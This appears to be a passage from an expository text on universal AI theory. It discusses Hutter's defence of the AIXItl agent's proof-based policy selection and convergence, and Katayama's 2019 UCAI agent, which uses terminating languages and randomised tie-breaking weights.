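Hutter points out that AIXItl outdoes only policies that can justify their actions with high claims. A policy may choose excellent actions quickly but take far too long to prove much about the reward they will bring. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, working out a good action can be completely separated from justifying it in some way. But he grants that the justification might not translate into a reasonable estimate of $V_\xi^\pi$ in the time available. This concession seems to me to outweigh his reply, since people and chess programs often choose well without any rigorous lower bound on expected reward.

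A valid policy may also have no proof of at most $l_P$ bits, or no proof at all. For instance, its claims might depend on a mathematical conjecture that is true but unprovable in the chosen logic. Policies that check themselves in every cycle avoid part of this difficulty, because the proof has to cover only the checking procedure, but they must still claim 0 whenever the check fails.

Switching between policies can also limit AIXItl, because one policy may steer the environment into a situation that only that policy can handle. In chess, for example, it is usually very hard to continue another player's strategy in the middle of a game, but changing players between games is easy. Hutter therefore expects no problem in environments made up of independent episodes, and perhaps none where the episodes are only loosely connected.

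Hutter accepts the factor $2^l$ as a well-known drawback of methods that run every program. In the 2000 paper, he suggests replacing blind enumeration with heuristic search, genetic algorithms or better theorem provers, but he expects that removing the factor without losing universality will be very difficult. He admits that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level", but argues that reducing the AI problem to questions of computation is itself progress.

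Hutter also compares AIXItl to human thinking, in which a person considers several reactions, estimates their consequences and picks the best. AIXItl needs rigorous proofs for its estimates and finds them by exhaustive search. Hutter thinks this makes it slower than human thought but does not make its actions worse.

The 2000 paper states that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behaviour as $l$ and $t$ grow. In the later account, Hutter is more cautious, expecting convergence "in some sense" and adding that $l_P$ must grow too. A fixed $l_P$ allows only finitely many proofs, and so only finitely many policies to choose from, however large $l$ and $t$ become. Convergence is expected because a policy can approximate the best possible value from below, stop after $i$ steps and claim the value it has found. Such policies are provably valid, and their claims approach the best value as $i$ grows.

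### A computable agent without a length limit

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) proposes a different computable agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). UCAI keeps AIXI's formula but draws its environment programs from a language in which every computation finishes. Typed lambda calculi, a family of simple formal programming languages, can provide this. An environment may interact forever, but it must return each percept after a finite number of steps.

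The environments must still reproduce the history exactly, but they can be of any length, so UCAI always has some that match. It calculates the value of each action directly, so it needs no proofs about policies.

The sum over environments is infinite, but UCAI has to compute only enough of it to tell which action is best, because very long programs have too little combined weight to reverse a clear difference. With the weights from the lever example, pulling the right lever is worth 0.45 more than pulling the left one, out of a possible 10. Before UCAI divides by the total weight of the surviving environments, that difference is less than $2^{-65}$. The programs UCAI has not yet examined can add at most ten times their combined weight to either action's value, so the choice is certain once that weight falls below about $2^{-69}$. Each further random bit in the history halves the weight of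 the surviving programs, so UCAI has to examine longer ones.

Katayama proves that a program can calculate these action values to any precision. If two actions have exactly the same value, however, comparing their digits never ends. UCAI avoids such ties by giving program $q$ the weight

$$2^{-\text{length}(q)}\,\big(1 - \delta\, d(q)\big)$$

where $d(q)$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is tiny, for example $2^{-64}$. With probability 1, UCAI can then choose its action exactly. It uses lazy evaluation, a technique that postpones each calculation until something needs the result, to skip environments that cannot affect the choice. The time this saves is unpredictable. If there is a deadline, UCAI can choose at random among the actions that are still tied for best at the precision it has reached.

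The claim in the paper's title depends on the common description of AIXItl. Katayama takes $l$ and $t$ to be limits on environment programs and points out that a terminating language can express every Turing machine with a timeout, and more. This makes UCAI's class of environments broader than the limited mixture's, but it does not show that UCAI is more powerful than Hutter's algorithm, because the claims in that algorithm are about a value that includes environments of every length and running time. AIXItl has a fixed bound on its time per cycle but may miss good policies that lack proofs, while UCAI needs no such proofs but has no comparable time bound.
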